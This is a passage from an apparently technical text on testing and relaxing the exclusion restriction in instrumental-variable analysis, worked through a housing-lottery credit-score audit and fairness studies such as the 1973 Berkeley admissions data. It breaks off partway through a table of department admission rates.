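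For an audit, the search has to distinguish routes that bypass the proxy from routes that run through it. If other studies have found that winning a housing lottery improves people's health, that counts against the instrument if the improvement came from drier walls, but not if it came from the neighbourhood. Which routes bypass the proxy also depends on how the proxy is defined. If $P$ is an index of poverty and crime, and the prize flats are also closer to jobs, the shorter commute is a separate route.

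### Arguing for exclusion

Angrist and Krueger think good instruments usually come from detailed knowledge of the institutions that determine the variable of interest. Their best-known example is a 1991 study of how schooling affects earnings. Most American states made children start school in the calendar year they turned six, and the law typically let them leave at 16. Children born early in the year therefore started older and reached the leaving age with less schooling. Men born in the first quarter had about a tenth of a year less schooling than others, and Angrist and Krueger used this difference to estimate that a year of school raises earnings by about 10 per cent.

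The argument is persuasive because specific rules that anyone can look up explain the first stage, and it is hard to see why else a birthday should affect pay. It can also be tested. The leaving age does not constrain people who finish college, so their birthdays should make no difference, and Angrist and Krueger found none. *Bridging Methodologies* (2024) notes that Angrist and Krueger conceded in their 1991 paper that any other influence of birth season on earnings would call the approach into question. Because the first stage is only a tenth of a year, even a small influence could substantially bias the estimate. If being born in winter lowered earnings by half a per cent for some reason unrelated to schooling, that would account for half of the estimated return.

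Even weather can be a defensible instrument if the argument for it is narrow enough. Kathryn Graddy used storms at sea to estimate the demand for whiting at New York's Fulton fish market. High waves make fish harder to catch, but a restaurant owner's demand for whiting at a given price seems unlikely to depend on how high the waves were two days earlier. Imbens adds that the analysis could hold weather on land constant, in case it keeps buyers at home. In the averages he reports, log prices were about 0.33 higher after storms and log quantities 0.36 lower, so the estimated elasticity is about −1.1. If storms also cut log demand directly by 0.1, the true elasticity would be about −0.8. To explain away the whole estimate, storms would have to cut demand directly by about 30 per cent, which seems far-fetched.

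The defence of rainfall as an instrument for income in studies of civil war is less convincing. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, who started that literature in 2004, recognised that rain might also stop armies from reaching each other. They checked whether it reduced the extent of usable roads and found that it did not. A post on the World Bank's blog Development Impact calls this suggestive but not definitive, because the check covered only one of the many ways rain could affect conflict other than through income. Its author writes that river flooding in Zambia can cut off whole districts for months, and that bad weather also makes it harder to assemble large groups of people.

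Imbens recommends considering the argument for exclusion separately for each kind of person. Suppose, for example, that the housing voucher is valid only in better neighbourhoods. People who would stay where they are even if they won get nothing from it, so exclusion is credible for them. People who would have moved anyway get cheaper rent but no change of neighbourhood, so any effect of winning on them violates exclusion. The size of this violation depends on how many such people there are and how much rent the voucher pays, both of which the housing office may know. Compliers, who move only if they win, get both the new neighbourhood and the cheaper rent, and knowing more about them will not separate the two effects. To separate them, the auditor would need a city that paid people who lost the same subsidy to stay where they were.

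## Can data show that the exclusion restriction is false?

Data can sometimes contradict the exclusion restriction, but they can never confirm it. In the running example they can't even contradict it. Winning the lottery moves people one step down the index of neighbourhood disadvantage, so $P = -Z + W$. Each step of disadvantage lowers the credit score by 10 points, so $X = -10P + V$. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

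$$X = 10Z + (V - 10W).$$

This equation could also describe a different city, where neighbourhoods have no effect on credit scores and winning adds 10 points in some other way. The lottery is unrelated to $V$ and $W$, so it is also unrelated to $V - 10W$, and the draw is as fair in this city as in the original. The two cities would have identical records of who won, where people live and what they score. The instrumental estimate is −10 in both, although the true effect in the second city is zero. Any other proxy effect $b$ would also fit these records if the lottery had a direct effect of $(\beta - b)\pi$.

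Contradictions become possible when the proxy takes only a few values, because many people then have the same value whether they win or lose.

### An inequality that every valid instrument satisfies

Let $P$ be 1 for a poor neighbourhood and 0 for a better one, and sort credit scores into high and low. Suppose the records look like this:

| | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|
| Poor neighbourhood, high score | 70% | 30% |
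| Poor neighbourhood, low score | 5% | 50% |
| Better neighbourhood, high score | 20% | 10% |
| Better neighbourhood, low score | 5% | 10% |

Because the draw was fair, winners and losers are both representative of all applicants. So 70 per cent of applicants would live in a poor neighbourhood with a high score if they won, and 50 per cent would live in a poor neighbourhood with a low score if they lost. These groups total 120 per cent, so at least 20 per cent of applicants must belong to both. These people would live in a poor neighbourhood either way, but their score would depend on whether they won. Under the exclusion restriction, no such people exist. Finkelstein and Shpitser (2020), in *Deriving Bounds and Inequality Constraints Using Logical Relations Among Counterfactuals*, call two events contradictory if no one person could experience both.

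The general rule comes from Pearl (1995), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, who named it the instrumental inequality. For every value $p$ of the proxy,

$$\sum_x \max_z \Pr(P = p, X = x \mid Z = z) \le 1.$$

For each value of the feature, the auditor takes the highest probability of the combination of $p$ and $x$ across all values of the instrument, then adds up these probabilities. In the table, the sum is 1.2 for poor neighbourhoods and 0.3 for better ones.

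The proof is short. Let $U$ stand for everything else about a person that affects neighbourhood or credit score. If the instrument is valid, then

$$\Pr(p, x \mid z) = E_U\big[\Pr(x \mid p, U)\,\Pr(p \mid z, U)\big].$$

The second factor is at most 1 for every $z$. Replacing it with 1 and summing over $x$ gives the average of $\sum_x \Pr(x \mid p, U)$, which is 1.

The equation for $\Pr(p, x \mid z)$ relies on two assumptions. Exclusion keeps $z$ out of the first factor, and independence ensures that $U$ has the same distribution among winners and losers. A sum above 1 therefore shows that at least one of them is false, but not which. If the draw was certainly fair, as Pearl points out, the violation must come from a direct effect. If nobody randomised the instrument, a hidden common cause could be responsible instead. Pearl compares the result to Bell's inequality in quantum physics, which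 also limits how much correlation hidden common causes can explain. (With sex in place of the lottery and department in place of the neighbourhood, an auditor can use the inequality to look for direct discrimination in admissions.)

Sometimes no single dataset contains all three variables. A housing office may know where winners and losers live, while only a credit bureau knows their scores. Ramsahai (2007), in *Causal Bounds and Instruments*, derives a weaker condition for such cases. If 5 per cent of winners and 10 per cent of losers live in poor neighbourhoods, the lottery can have changed the type of neighbourhood for at most 15 per cent of people, so a 20-point gap between winners and losers in the share of high scores would contradict the assumptions. In one of Ramsahai's examples, a trial of a cholesterol drug, 61 per cent of the men assigned to the drug took it, and none of the others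 did. The share of men who responded was 46.5 percentage points higher in the assigned group, which is below 61, so the trial satisfies the condition.

The full inequality also misses many violations of the exclusion restriction. Suppose 45 per cent of winners and 55 per cent of losers live in poor neighbourhoods. Even if every winner had a high score and every loser a low one, the sum would be 100 per cent for poor neighbourhoods (45 + 55) and for better ones (55 + 45). The data would therefore satisfy the inequality however large the direct effect was.

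### Ruling out defiers makes the test stricter

The auditor can get a stricter test by also assuming monotonicity, which here means that nobody lives in a poor neighbourhood because they won. Anyone who lives in one despite winning would then also live there after losing. Call these people stayers. The losers in poor neighbourhoods are the stayers plus the compliers. If exclusion holds, stayers have the same scores whether they win or lose, so for any range of scores $B$,

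$$\Pr(P = 1, X \in B \mid Z = 0) \;\ge\; \Pr(P = 1, X \in B \mid Z = 1).$$

The difference between the two sides is the share of applicants who are compliers and would score within $B$ after losing, and a share can't be negative. The same inequality holds for better neighbourhoods, with winners and losers swapped.

Suppose again that 45 per cent of winners and 55 per cent of losers live in poor neighbourhoods. Suppose also that 30 per cent of winners both live in a poor neighbourhood and have a high score, compared with 25 per cent of losers. Compliers with high scores in poor neighbourhoods would then have to make up −5 per cent of all entrants, which is impossible, so at least one of exclusion, independence and monotonicity must be false. Pearl's inequality would not have detected this, because its sum for poor neighbourhoods is only 60 per cent, below the limit of 100 per cent.

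*A Test for Instrument Validity* (Kitagawa, 2015) turns these conditions into a statistical test and shows that they are the strongest that can be checked against the data, because any records that satisfy them could have come from a valid instrument. But the *Supplement to "A Test for Instrument Validity"* proves that the same records could also have come from an invalid one. In its construction, the people whose neighbourhood depends on the lottery all lose and everyone else wins, so the draw is far from random.

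Słoczyński and colleagues recommend the test but warn against treating a pass as evidence that the instrument is valid, especially when the first stage is strong. Suppose every applicant has a 50 per cent chance of a high score after losing, wherever they live, and winning directly raises that chance by the same amount for everyone. If 10 per cent of applicants are compliers, and the rest are split evenly between stayers and people who would leave a poor neighbourhood anyway, the inequalities fail once winning raises the chance above 59 per cent. If 60 per cent are compliers, they fail only above 87.5 per cent, so a larger direct effect can go undetected. Dividing the largest undetected direct effect by the first stage gives the largest undetected error in the estimate, about 91 percentage points with few compliers and 62.5 with many. Dividing scores more finely than high and low would detect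 more violations, but an instrument can clearly pass and still give a useless estimate.

Słoczyński and colleagues applied such tests to three published studies. They found no evidence against using the Oregon health insurance lottery as an instrument, or against an instrument based on whether an employer offers a retirement plan. The tests rejected Philadelphia's most lenient bail judge as an instrument for pretrial detention, with a p-value of 0.0001 in one version and 0.02 in another. This rejection does not show that exclusion fails, because monotonicity is also doubtful there: a judge who is lenient overall may be strict about certain offences.

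The result can also depend on whether the analyst includes covariates. Kitagawa's test rejects growing up near a college as an instrument for a college degree if the analyst ignores family background and region. In *Testing Instrument Validity with Covariates*, Carr and Kitagawa (2021) included covariates and did not reject it. They did reject an instrument based on the school-leaving age, the kind Frölich and Huber used for education.

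### How often a test catches a bad instrument

*Testing IV Validity and LATE Interpretation Using Flexible Covariate Specifications* (Krumme and Westphal, 2026) proposes a test that compares averages and can include many covariates. In the housing example, the auditor can directly observe the average score of stayers who won. Stayers who lost are mixed in with compliers, but the auditor knows their share of the mixture. Their average must lie between what it would be if they had the lowest scores in the mixture and what it would be if they had the highest. If the average for stayers who won falls outside this range, one of the assumptions is false.

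With the same 45 and 55 per cent as before, stayers make up 82 per cent of the losers in poor neighbourhoods. If those losers' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 600 and a standard deviation of 50, the limits on the stayers' average are about 584 and 616. Suppose the stayers among them also average 600, and winning directly adds 15 points to everyone's score. Winning stayers then average 615, which is within the limits, so the test doesn't detect the violation however many records the auditor has. Because only a tenth of applicants are compliers, those 15 points shift the instrumental estimate by 150.

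Krumme and Westphal simulated an instrument with the same shares of people and a direct effect as large as the effect of the treatment. In a large sample, the instrumental estimate would be 11 times the true effect. At the 5 per cent level, their test rejected this instrument in 49.5 per cent of samples of 250 people and 61 per cent of samples of 1,000. An older test by Huber and Mellace, run without covariates, rejected it in 19 per cent of the smaller samples and 35.5 per cent of the larger ones. When the instrument was valid, Krumme and Westphal's test rejected it in no more than 5 per cent of samples. These rates are respectable for a statistical test, but an auditor with 1,000 records would still fail to detect an instrument this biased about four times in ten.

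Other recent work extends these tests to more settings. Kaido and Ponomarev (2025), in *Testing Exclusion and Shape Restrictions in Potential Outcomes Models*, generalise the 120 per cent argument. Their method lists every combination of instrument, proxy and feature, and marks each pair of combinations that could not both occur for the same person. If every pair in a set is marked, the probabilities of the combinations in that set can add up to at most 1. In their simulations, covariates and instruments with many values made violations much easier to detect, though some remained hard to find. *Testing Sign Agreement* (2026) removes the need to specify in advance which way the instrument moves people. *Instrument Validity Tests with Causal Forests* uses machine learning to search for violations in subgroups. This would help if, for example, a housing voucher raised the scores of families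 and lowered those of single people, and the two effects cancelled in the full sample.

### A continuous proxy

None of these tests works on the original index of neighbourhood disadvantage, because the 120 per cent argument needs people who would live at the same level of disadvantage whether they won or lost. On a continuous index, everyone could always move at least slightly, and that move could account for any change in their score. In *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables*, Gunsilius (2018) proved Pearl's conjecture that no data could contradict the assumptions when the proxy is continuous.

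The proof constructs a rule for how the lottery moves people, under which a person's neighbourhood and unrecorded characteristics together reveal whether they won. Any direct effect of winning can then be rewritten as an effect of the neighbourhood. So even with unlimited data, no test can reject invalid instruments more often than it is allowed to reject valid ones.

The rules in this proof are so jagged that moving a hundredth of a step might change a score by 100 points. Gunsilius shows that contradictions become possible again if effects are continuous or always run in one direction, but expects practical tests based on such weak assumptions to have little power. *Testing Identifying Assumptions in Parametric Separable Models* (Goff, Kédagni and Wu, 2024) instead assumes a specific formula for the outcome, so a rejection might mean only that the formula is wrong.

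Splitting the index into two categories, poor and better neighbourhoods, doesn't solve the problem either. A winner who moves from disadvantage 9 to disadvantage 8 might stay in the "poor" category but gain 10 points. In the two-category data, this looks like a direct effect of the lottery, so the test could reject a valid lottery.

### Comparing two instruments

With two instruments, an auditor can check whether they give the same answer. If both are valid and the proxy has the same effect on everyone, the two estimates should differ only by chance. The usual check is an over-identification test, named for the fact that there are more instruments than the estimate needs. The classic version, due to Sargan, has three steps:

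1. Estimate $\beta$ by two-stage least squares with both instruments.
2. Subtract $\hat\beta P$ from each person's credit score.
3. Test whether the instruments predict what is left.

With a single instrument this test is empty, because the estimate is by definition the number that leaves nothing for the instrument to predict.

Two instruments can give the same estimate even when both violate the exclusion restriction. In large samples the estimates are $\beta + \delta_1/\pi_1$ and $\beta + \delta_2/\pi_2$, so agreement shows only that the two errors are equal. Suppose one lottery's voucher moves winners a full step and directly adds 3 points to their scores by paying part of the rent. A second lottery offers a voucher worth half as much, which moves winners half a step and adds 1.5 points. Both estimates are −13, which is 3 points too high, and the instruments pass the test. Instruments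 with similar designs are likely to share flaws, so agreement is more reassuring when the most plausible flaws of the two instruments are unrelated. The test can also miss a real difference when the estimates are imprecise. If each has a standard error of 2 points, a gap of 3 points between them could easily be chance.

Valid instruments can also give different estimates, because they may have different compliers. Suppose, as before, that living in a poor neighbourhood lowers the scores of racial group members by 6 points and everyone else's by 12. A lottery whose compliers are five-sixths group members would give an estimate of −7, and one whose compliers are one-sixth group members would give −11. With enough data, an over-identification test would reject this pair even though both lotteries are valid.

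### Placebo tests

Researchers often use falsification tests, also called placebo tests, which look for an association that should not exist if the instrument is valid. In *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs*, Danieli, Nevo and colleagues (2023) surveyed highly cited economics papers that use instruments and found such tests in 51 per cent of them.

Three-quarters of the papers with such tests checked whether the instrument predicts something it shouldn't. For example, a study of how Fox News affects voting used the channel's position in the local cable line-up as its instrument, because people watch low-numbered channels more. If that position were related to how an area voted in 1996, cable companies might have been taking local politics into account. A housing auditor could similarly compare winners' and losers' credit scores from the year before the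 draw. This mainly tests independence, because the vouchers couldn't have affected those earlier scores.

About a quarter of the papers checked whether the outcome is related to something that resembles the instrument but doesn't affect the treatment. For example, a study of whether American food aid causes conflict used US wheat production as its instrument, and checked whether orange production also predicts conflict. Oranges depend on similar weather but are not sent as aid. Danieli and colleagues point out that good harvests of wheat and oranges tend to coincide, so oranges could predict conflict even if wheat affects it only through aid. The analyst therefore has to hold wheat production constant, but only 24 per cent of papers with this kind of test made the equivalent adjustment. With enough data, the unadjusted tests would find problems in valid designs.

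A more direct check of exclusion uses people whose proxy the instrument cannot change. Suppose some applicants care for a relative next door and would stay where they are even if they won. Winning can't affect their scores through the neighbourhood, so in a fair draw any gap between the winners and losers in this group is a direct effect of winning. The auditor has to identify these people from information recorded before the draw. Selecting everyone who stayed in a poor neighbourhood would include compliers among the losers but not among the winners.

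Angrist and Krueger used a check like this and found that season of birth made no difference to the earnings of college graduates. How much this supports their instrument depends on the precision of the result, because their estimates imply that being born early in the year lowered men's earnings by only about 1 per cent overall. A placebo estimate with a margin of error of about 1 per cent could not distinguish a valid instrument from one that affected earnings entirely through routes other than schooling.

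The placebo group also has to be exposed to the same side effects as everyone else. If the housing voucher is valid only in better neighbourhoods, the carers get nothing from it, and the test passes even if cheaper rent raises the compliers' scores. If the voucher is valid anywhere and adds 3 points to everyone's score, carers who won score 3 points higher than carers who lost. The auditor can then subtract those 3 points from the 13-point gap among all applicants and recover the estimate of −10. If the voucher might help carers more or less than other people, the 3 points are still a useful starting guess for a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how the estimate changes with the size of the violation.

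## What can be concluded when the exclusion restriction is doubtful?

An instrument that also affects the outcome by a route other than the proxy is still useful if the auditor knows roughly how large that other effect is. Winners of the housing voucher, which also pays part of the rent, live one step lower on the disadvantage index than losers and score 13 points higher. If the help with rent accounts for between 0 and 5 of those points, the neighbourhood accounts for the other 8 to 13. Each additional step of disadvantage then lowers the score by between 8 and 13 points.

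### Assuming a range instead of zero

Conley, Hansen and Rossi (2012), in *Plausibly Exogenous*, turned this reasoning into a general method. Instead of setting $\delta$, the direct effect of winning, to zero, the analyst chooses a range of values for it. For each value $\delta_0$ in the range, the analyst subtracts $\delta_0$ from every winner's score and computes the instrumental estimate from the adjusted scores:

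$$\hat\beta(\delta_0) = \frac{13 - \delta_0}{-1}.$$

At the correct $\delta_0$, the subtraction removes the side effect and the instrument is valid again. The auditor doesn't know which value is correct, so the result is a set of estimates, one for each value considered. Sampling error widens the range of estimates slightly. With 10,000 records, combining the 95 per cent intervals for every $\delta_0$ between 0 and 5 gives a range from −13.8 to −7.1.

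We can be more confident about the sign of the effect than its size, because $\delta$ would have to reach 13 for the neighbourhood to have no effect. The same $\delta$ causes a larger error when the lottery is weaker, since the error is $\delta/\pi$. In the table, the true effect stays at −10 points and the true side effect at 3 points.

| Winning moves people by | Winners score higher by | Effect if δ is between 0 and 5 | Effect is negative if δ is below |
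|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 13 | −13 to −8 | 13 |
| 0.5 steps | 8 | −16 to −6 | 8 |
| 0.25 steps | 5.5 | −22 to −2 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 steps | 4 | −40 to +10 | 4 |

A range for the effect can be enough to correct a predictor. If the effect is between −13 and −8 points per step, a lender who uses $X + 10.5P$ leaves an effect of at most 2.5 points per step in either direction, whereas deleting the neighbourhood leaves an effect of 8 to 13 points. With the quarter-step lottery, the midpoint is −12 and the correction could be wrong by 10 points per step. If the true effect were only −2, deleting the neighbourhood would be better, because it would leave an effect of 2 points per step rather than 10.

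Conley and colleagues also let the analyst treat some values of $\delta$ as more likely than others. If the auditor's beliefs about $\delta$ follow a bell curve centred on 2.5, with about 95 per cent of the probability between 0 and 5, the interval for the one-step lottery is −13.1 to −7.9. A hundred times as many records would shorten it by only 0.3 points, because nearly all the uncertainty is about $\delta$.

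The hard part is justifying the range. In *Beyond plausibly exogenous*, van Kippersluis and Rietveld (2018) propose basing it on an estimate of the direct effect among people whose treatment the instrument does not change, such as the carers who would not move even if they won. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 applicants are carers, and the winners among them score 3 points higher than the losers. The margin of error is about 5.3 points, so $\delta$ could be between −2.3 and 8.3, and the effect between −15.3 and −4.7. This is wider than the original range, but the auditor no longer has to guess $\delta$, only to assume that the voucher's direct effect is the same for carers as for everyone else.

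A second lottery can narrow the range. Suppose its winners also move one step but score only 9 points higher than its losers, and that its side effect is also between 0 and 5 points. Taken alone, this lottery's results imply an effect between −9 and −4. If neighbourhoods affect everyone equally, the true effect must be in both lotteries' ranges, so it is between −9 and −8.

### How strong would an omitted variable have to be?

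Choosing a range for $\delta$ is harder when a prize has many side effects, or when the instrument was not randomly assigned and may share causes with the outcome. Cinelli and Hazlett (2025), in *An Omitted Variable Bias Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Instrumental Variables*, instead calculate how strong the omitted variables would have to be to overturn the result.

They describe an omitted variable by two percentages: how much of the variation in the instrument it explains, $R^2_Z$, and how much of the variation in the outcome, $R^2_X$. Both refer to variation that the recorded covariates leave unexplained and, for the outcome, that the instrument leaves unexplained too. Omitting the variable shifts the reduced form by

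$$\sqrt{R^2_X \cdot \frac{R^2_Z}{1 - R^2_Z}} \times \frac{s_X}{s_Z},$$

where $s_X$ and $s_Z$ are the standard deviations of that unexplained variation. The reduced form is the numerator of the instrumental estimate, so omitted variables can bring the estimate to zero only if they can bring the reduced form to zero. The first stage matters for a different reason. If omitted variables could reverse its sign, the estimate could be arbitrarily large in either direction.

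The robustness value is the smallest percentage of the variation in both the instrument and the outcome that omitted variables would have to explain for the 95 per cent interval to include zero. The extreme robustness value is the smallest percentage of the variation in the instrument alone that they would have to explain, in the worst case where they explain all the remaining variation in the outcome.

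Cinelli and Hazlett apply this to Card's study of schooling, which uses growing up near a four-year college as the instrument. Among 3,010 men, those who grew up near one had 0.32 more years of schooling and earned 4.2 per cent more. A year of schooling therefore appears to raise wages by 13.2 per cent, with an interval from 2.5 to 28.5 per cent. The robustness value is only 0.67 per cent, and the extreme robustness value is 0.05 per cent.

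An analyst can judge whether the robustness value of 0.67 per cent is large by using a recorded covariate as a benchmark. A hidden variable as strong as living in a metropolitan area would explain about 0.64 per cent of the variation in the instrument and 2.0 per cent of the variation in wages. The first figure is just below the robustness value, but the second is three times as high, and together they would overturn the result by widening the interval to between −2 and 40 per cent. A hidden variable as strong as race would have nearly the same effect. According to the guide to iv.sensemakr, the software for this method, parental income is a confounder that could plausibly be at least this strong.

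In a study of about 1,000 people, an estimate must be at least 2.28 times its standard error, instead of the usual 1.96, to withstand an omitted variable that explains 1 per cent of both the instrument and the outcome. In a study of a million people, the threshold rises to 12. With 100,000 records, even a first stage with an F-statistic of 100 has an extreme robustness value of only about 0.1 per cent.

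The voucher lottery has a much higher robustness value, about 18 per cent for 10,000 records, but this value is of little use for assessing the help with rent that winners receive. Every winner gets this help and no loser does, so it explains 100 per cent of the variation in who won, and the formula divides by zero. Cinelli and Hazlett accept that a single parameter like $\delta$ may suit cases where the only problem is a direct effect of the instrument.

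Benchmarks can also mislead when the instrument is a lottery. If the draw is fair, a hidden variable as strong as age or education will look harmless, but this is no evidence about the side effects of winning. A recorded side effect, such as savings, would be a better benchmark.

Even in other designs, the comparison between hidden and recorded variables depends on how the analyst defines their strength. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that their relative importance can be defined in many ways, each leading to a different robustness check. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists the use of knowledge about relative importance in sensitivity analysis as an open problem.

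Few researchers run formal sensitivity analyses. Cinelli and Hazlett report that only one of the 27 instrumental-variable papers in the *American Economic Review* in 2020 included one for unobserved variables, and none of 34 in two leading sociology journals between 2004 and 2022 did. Yen (2026), in *Quantifying Omitted Variable Bias in Nonlinear Instrumental Variable Estimators*, extends this kind of analysis to average effects on compliers, using machine learning to adjust for covariates. In a job-training experiment, the first stage was robust to omitted variables, but the estimated effects of the training were more sensitive.

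### Two measurements of a hidden cause

An auditor without a usable instrument may have imperfect measurements of the hidden cause. Suppose records of race are correct and family wealth $U$ is the only remaining confounder, so comparing people within the same group gives −12 instead of −10. Nobody recorded $U$, but the auditor knows the value of each applicant's parental home, $H$, and has answers to a survey about childhood living standards, $S$. Each measurement equals wealth plus unrelated noise, and the noise makes up half of its variation.

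Adding $H$ to the regression as a covariate improves the estimate only to −11.3, and adding the average of $H$ and $S$ improves it to −11. Proximal causal inference can remove the bias entirely by using the two measurements differently. Write $H = U + e$, where $e$ is the noise, and substitute $H - e$ for wealth in the equation for the credit score. Within each group, apart from a constant,

$$X = \beta P + hH + (N_X - he).$$

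Ordinary regression fails because $H$ is correlated with its own noise. But the survey answers are unrelated to that noise, so they can serve as an instrument for $H$. Taking covariances with $P$ and then with $S$ gives two equations,

$$-12 = \beta - 0.5h, \qquad 7 = -0.5\beta + 0.5h,$$

and the solution is $\beta = -10$ and $h = 4$.

This method needs its own exclusion restriction. The survey answers must be connected to the credit score only through wealth and neighbourhood. If each unit of $S$ directly added 1 point to the score, the estimate would be −9. The applicant's neighbourhood must also have no effect on the value of the parental home, and there must be enough measurements to capture every hidden cause.

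Liu, Altman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Detecting clinician implicit biases in diagnoses using proximal causal inference*, used this method on the UK Biobank, a health database of about 500,000 people. They tested whether characteristics such as race, sex or income affect a patient's diagnosis other than through the patient's actual health, and they interpret such a direct effect as implicit bias among clinicians. Here the hidden variable, true health, lies between the characteristic and the diagnosis instead of confounding them, but the algebra is similar. Blood pressure and laboratory results, which a clinician might use, take the place of $H$. Survey answers about pain, sleep and mental health, which clinicians supposedly do not see, take the place of $S$.

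The design requires that a patient's characteristics affect the laboratory results only through health, and that the survey answers do not influence the diagnosis. The measurements must also capture every aspect of health that matters for the diagnosis, and the main effects must be linear. In partly simulated data with a true effect of 0.5, the method gave 0.54 and 0.53. Ordinary regression with all the measurements as covariates gave 1.10 and 1.39.

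In the real data, however, Liu and colleagues examined 102 combinations of a characteristic and a diagnosis, and the full sets of measurements failed their validity tests. They then used an algorithm to select measurements that would pass, which produced valid results by their criteria for 34 combinations. Passing the tests is weaker evidence of validity when the measurements were selected to pass them. Liu and colleagues advise others to make this selection on separate data but did not do so themselves, because they meant only to demonstrate the method.

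Some of the results are also hard to believe. The estimated effect of being a woman on being diagnosed with heart disease was −0.19 (margin of error 0.06). Taken as a change in probability, this implies that at least 19 per cent of participants would have the diagnosis if clinicians treated everyone as they treat men, but only 10.7 per cent have it. Removing a few influential patients made the estimate much smaller. Another estimate suggested that clinicians were biased towards diagnosing chronic kidney disease in Black patients (0.14). Liu and colleagues had expected the opposite, because many doctors at the time used a formula that missed kidney disease in Black patients.

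The data may explain some of this. The biobank took its laboratory measurements when people enrolled, so the diagnosing clinicians may never have seen the results. The diagnoses also come from hospital records, which leave out primary care.

### Bounds when nothing measures the hidden cause

An auditor who has neither an instrument nor measurements of the hidden cause can still assume a limit on that cause's strength. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, do this for three quantities: the direct effect of a protected attribute on an outcome, its indirect effect through intermediate variables, and the association that comes from background variables.

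A number $\Gamma$ limits how strong the hidden confounding can be, with $\Gamma = 1$ meaning there is none. Suppose half of the offenders with a certain recorded background are non-white, and 30 per cent of all those offenders grew up in care, which nobody recorded. At $\Gamma = 2$, between 20 and 40 per cent of the non-white offenders could have grown up in care. For any chosen $\Gamma$, Schröder and colleagues derive bounds on each quantity and show that they are as narrow as the assumptions allow.

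In simulated data, the bounds contained the true effects whenever $\Gamma$ was large enough, while estimates that ignored hidden confounding were wrong. Schröder and colleagues also trained a prediction model to keep the worst-case effects close to zero. In one simulation, the upper bound on the direct effect was 0.14 for an ordinary model, 0.06 for a model trained for fairness assuming no hidden confounding, and 0.01 for theirs. They then predicted sentences for drug offences from a survey of US prisoners. The ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while theirs predicted similar sentences for both groups. The true effects in these data are unknown, so the similar predictions show that the training worked as intended but do not test the choice of $\Gamma$.

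In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) use records from before a treatment existed, so they can sometimes avoid assuming any limit on confounding. They ask whether patients who would die without a drug are equally likely to get it in every racial group. Nobody can observe whether a treated patient would have died untreated, but the older records show how often similar patients died when the drug wasn't available.

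Suppose 90 out of 100 patients would die without a drug, and doctors give it to 50. Even if those 50 include all ten patients who would have survived anyway, at least 40 of the 90 who needed the drug got it. The treatment rate among patients in need is therefore between 44 and 56 per cent, whatever information doctors used. A lender could audit a payment-relief scheme the same way, using records from before the scheme to estimate how many borrowers would default without help. But if 20 per cent of borrowers would default and 10 per cent get relief, the rate among those in need could be anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent. Computing the bounds separately for different kinds of borrowers and averaging them can narrow this range.

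Byun and colleagues applied the method to Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for Covid-19. Deaths were rarer than prescriptions, so without a limit on confounding the bounds ruled nothing out. They therefore limited confounding by assuming that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those who would survive untreated were at most $\gamma$ times as likely to get the drug as those who would die, and vice versa. Black patients in need had a lower treatment rate than white patients for any $\gamma$ up to 1.11, and than Asian patients for any $\gamma$ up to 1.21.

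For comparison, having diabetes changed a patient's chance of treatment by an estimated factor of at most 1.09. A hidden influence only slightly stronger than diabetes could therefore explain the gap between Black and white patients. The method also assumes that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the risk of dying without treatment did not change over time. This is doubtful for Covid-19, because Paxlovid became available in December 2021, just as the Omicron variant was changing how dangerous an infection was.

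*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) later applied sensitivity analysis to three other weaknesses in fairness data: inaccurate outcome labels, unrepresentative samples, and company policies that influence the outcome, such as an interest rate that makes a loan harder to repay. All 14 standard datasets it examined had at least one of these problems, and about 60 per cent had all three. Realistic amounts of bias often made the bounds on fairness metrics too wide to be useful. Demographic parity, which compares only the rates of favourable decisions, was the most robust metric, and measures that compare how often predictions come true were the most fragile.

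### What the auditor has to believe

Each method replaces the exclusion restriction, or the assumption of no hidden confounding, with something else that the data cannot confirm.

| Method | What it provides | What the auditor has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Conley and colleagues | A range for the proxy effect | The instrument's side effect is within the chosen range |
| Cinelli and Hazlett | The strength of violation that would overturn an estimate | No omitted variables are that strong |
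| Proximal inference, as in Liu and colleagues | An effect with hidden variables held constant | The measurements capture everything hidden and have no forbidden links with the cause or the outcome |
| Schröder and colleagues | Bounds on effects of the protected attribute | Hidden confounding is no stronger than Γ |
| Byun and colleagues | Bounds on treatment rates among people in need | Risk without treatment has stayed the same, and often also that confounding is no stronger than γ |

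For the housing audit, $\delta$ is probably the easiest of these to support with evidence, such as data from a city that paid the same subsidy to people who stayed where they were. It is harder to think of a study that would determine $\Gamma$, which covers every hidden cause at once. The bounds of Schröder and colleagues and of Byun and colleagues do not bound the proxy effect, so a lender could not use them to choose the correction in $X + bP$.

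## Can the same reasoning test for direct discrimination?

The auditor in the housing example has to assume that the exclusion restriction holds, but in other audits it can be the hypothesis being tested. For example, a university may want to know whether its departments treat men and women differently. Here an applicant's sex replaces the lottery result, the department they apply to replaces the neighbourhood, and the admission decision replaces the credit score. The exclusion restriction now means that sex affects the decision only through the choice of department. This is the hypothesis that there is no direct discrimination, so data that contradict it are evidence of a direct effect.

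Relevance no longer matters, because the auditor doesn't divide by the first stage. The test still requires independence, which means that sex must share no hidden causes with the choice of department or with the decision.

### Berkeley, 1973

The best-known data of this kind come from applications for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley, in the autumn of 1973. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* that the university admitted about 44.2 per cent of the 8,442 men and 34.6 per cent of the 4,321 women. In 1975, the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues reported that the gap disappeared when they compared men and women who had applied to the same department. Few departments showed a significant difference, and about as many of those favoured women as favoured men. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected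 most applicants of either sex.

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups disappears or reverses within all or nearly all subgroups. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give figures for the six largest departments, which Berkeley identified only by letters.

| Department | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women | Male applicants | Female applicants |
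|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
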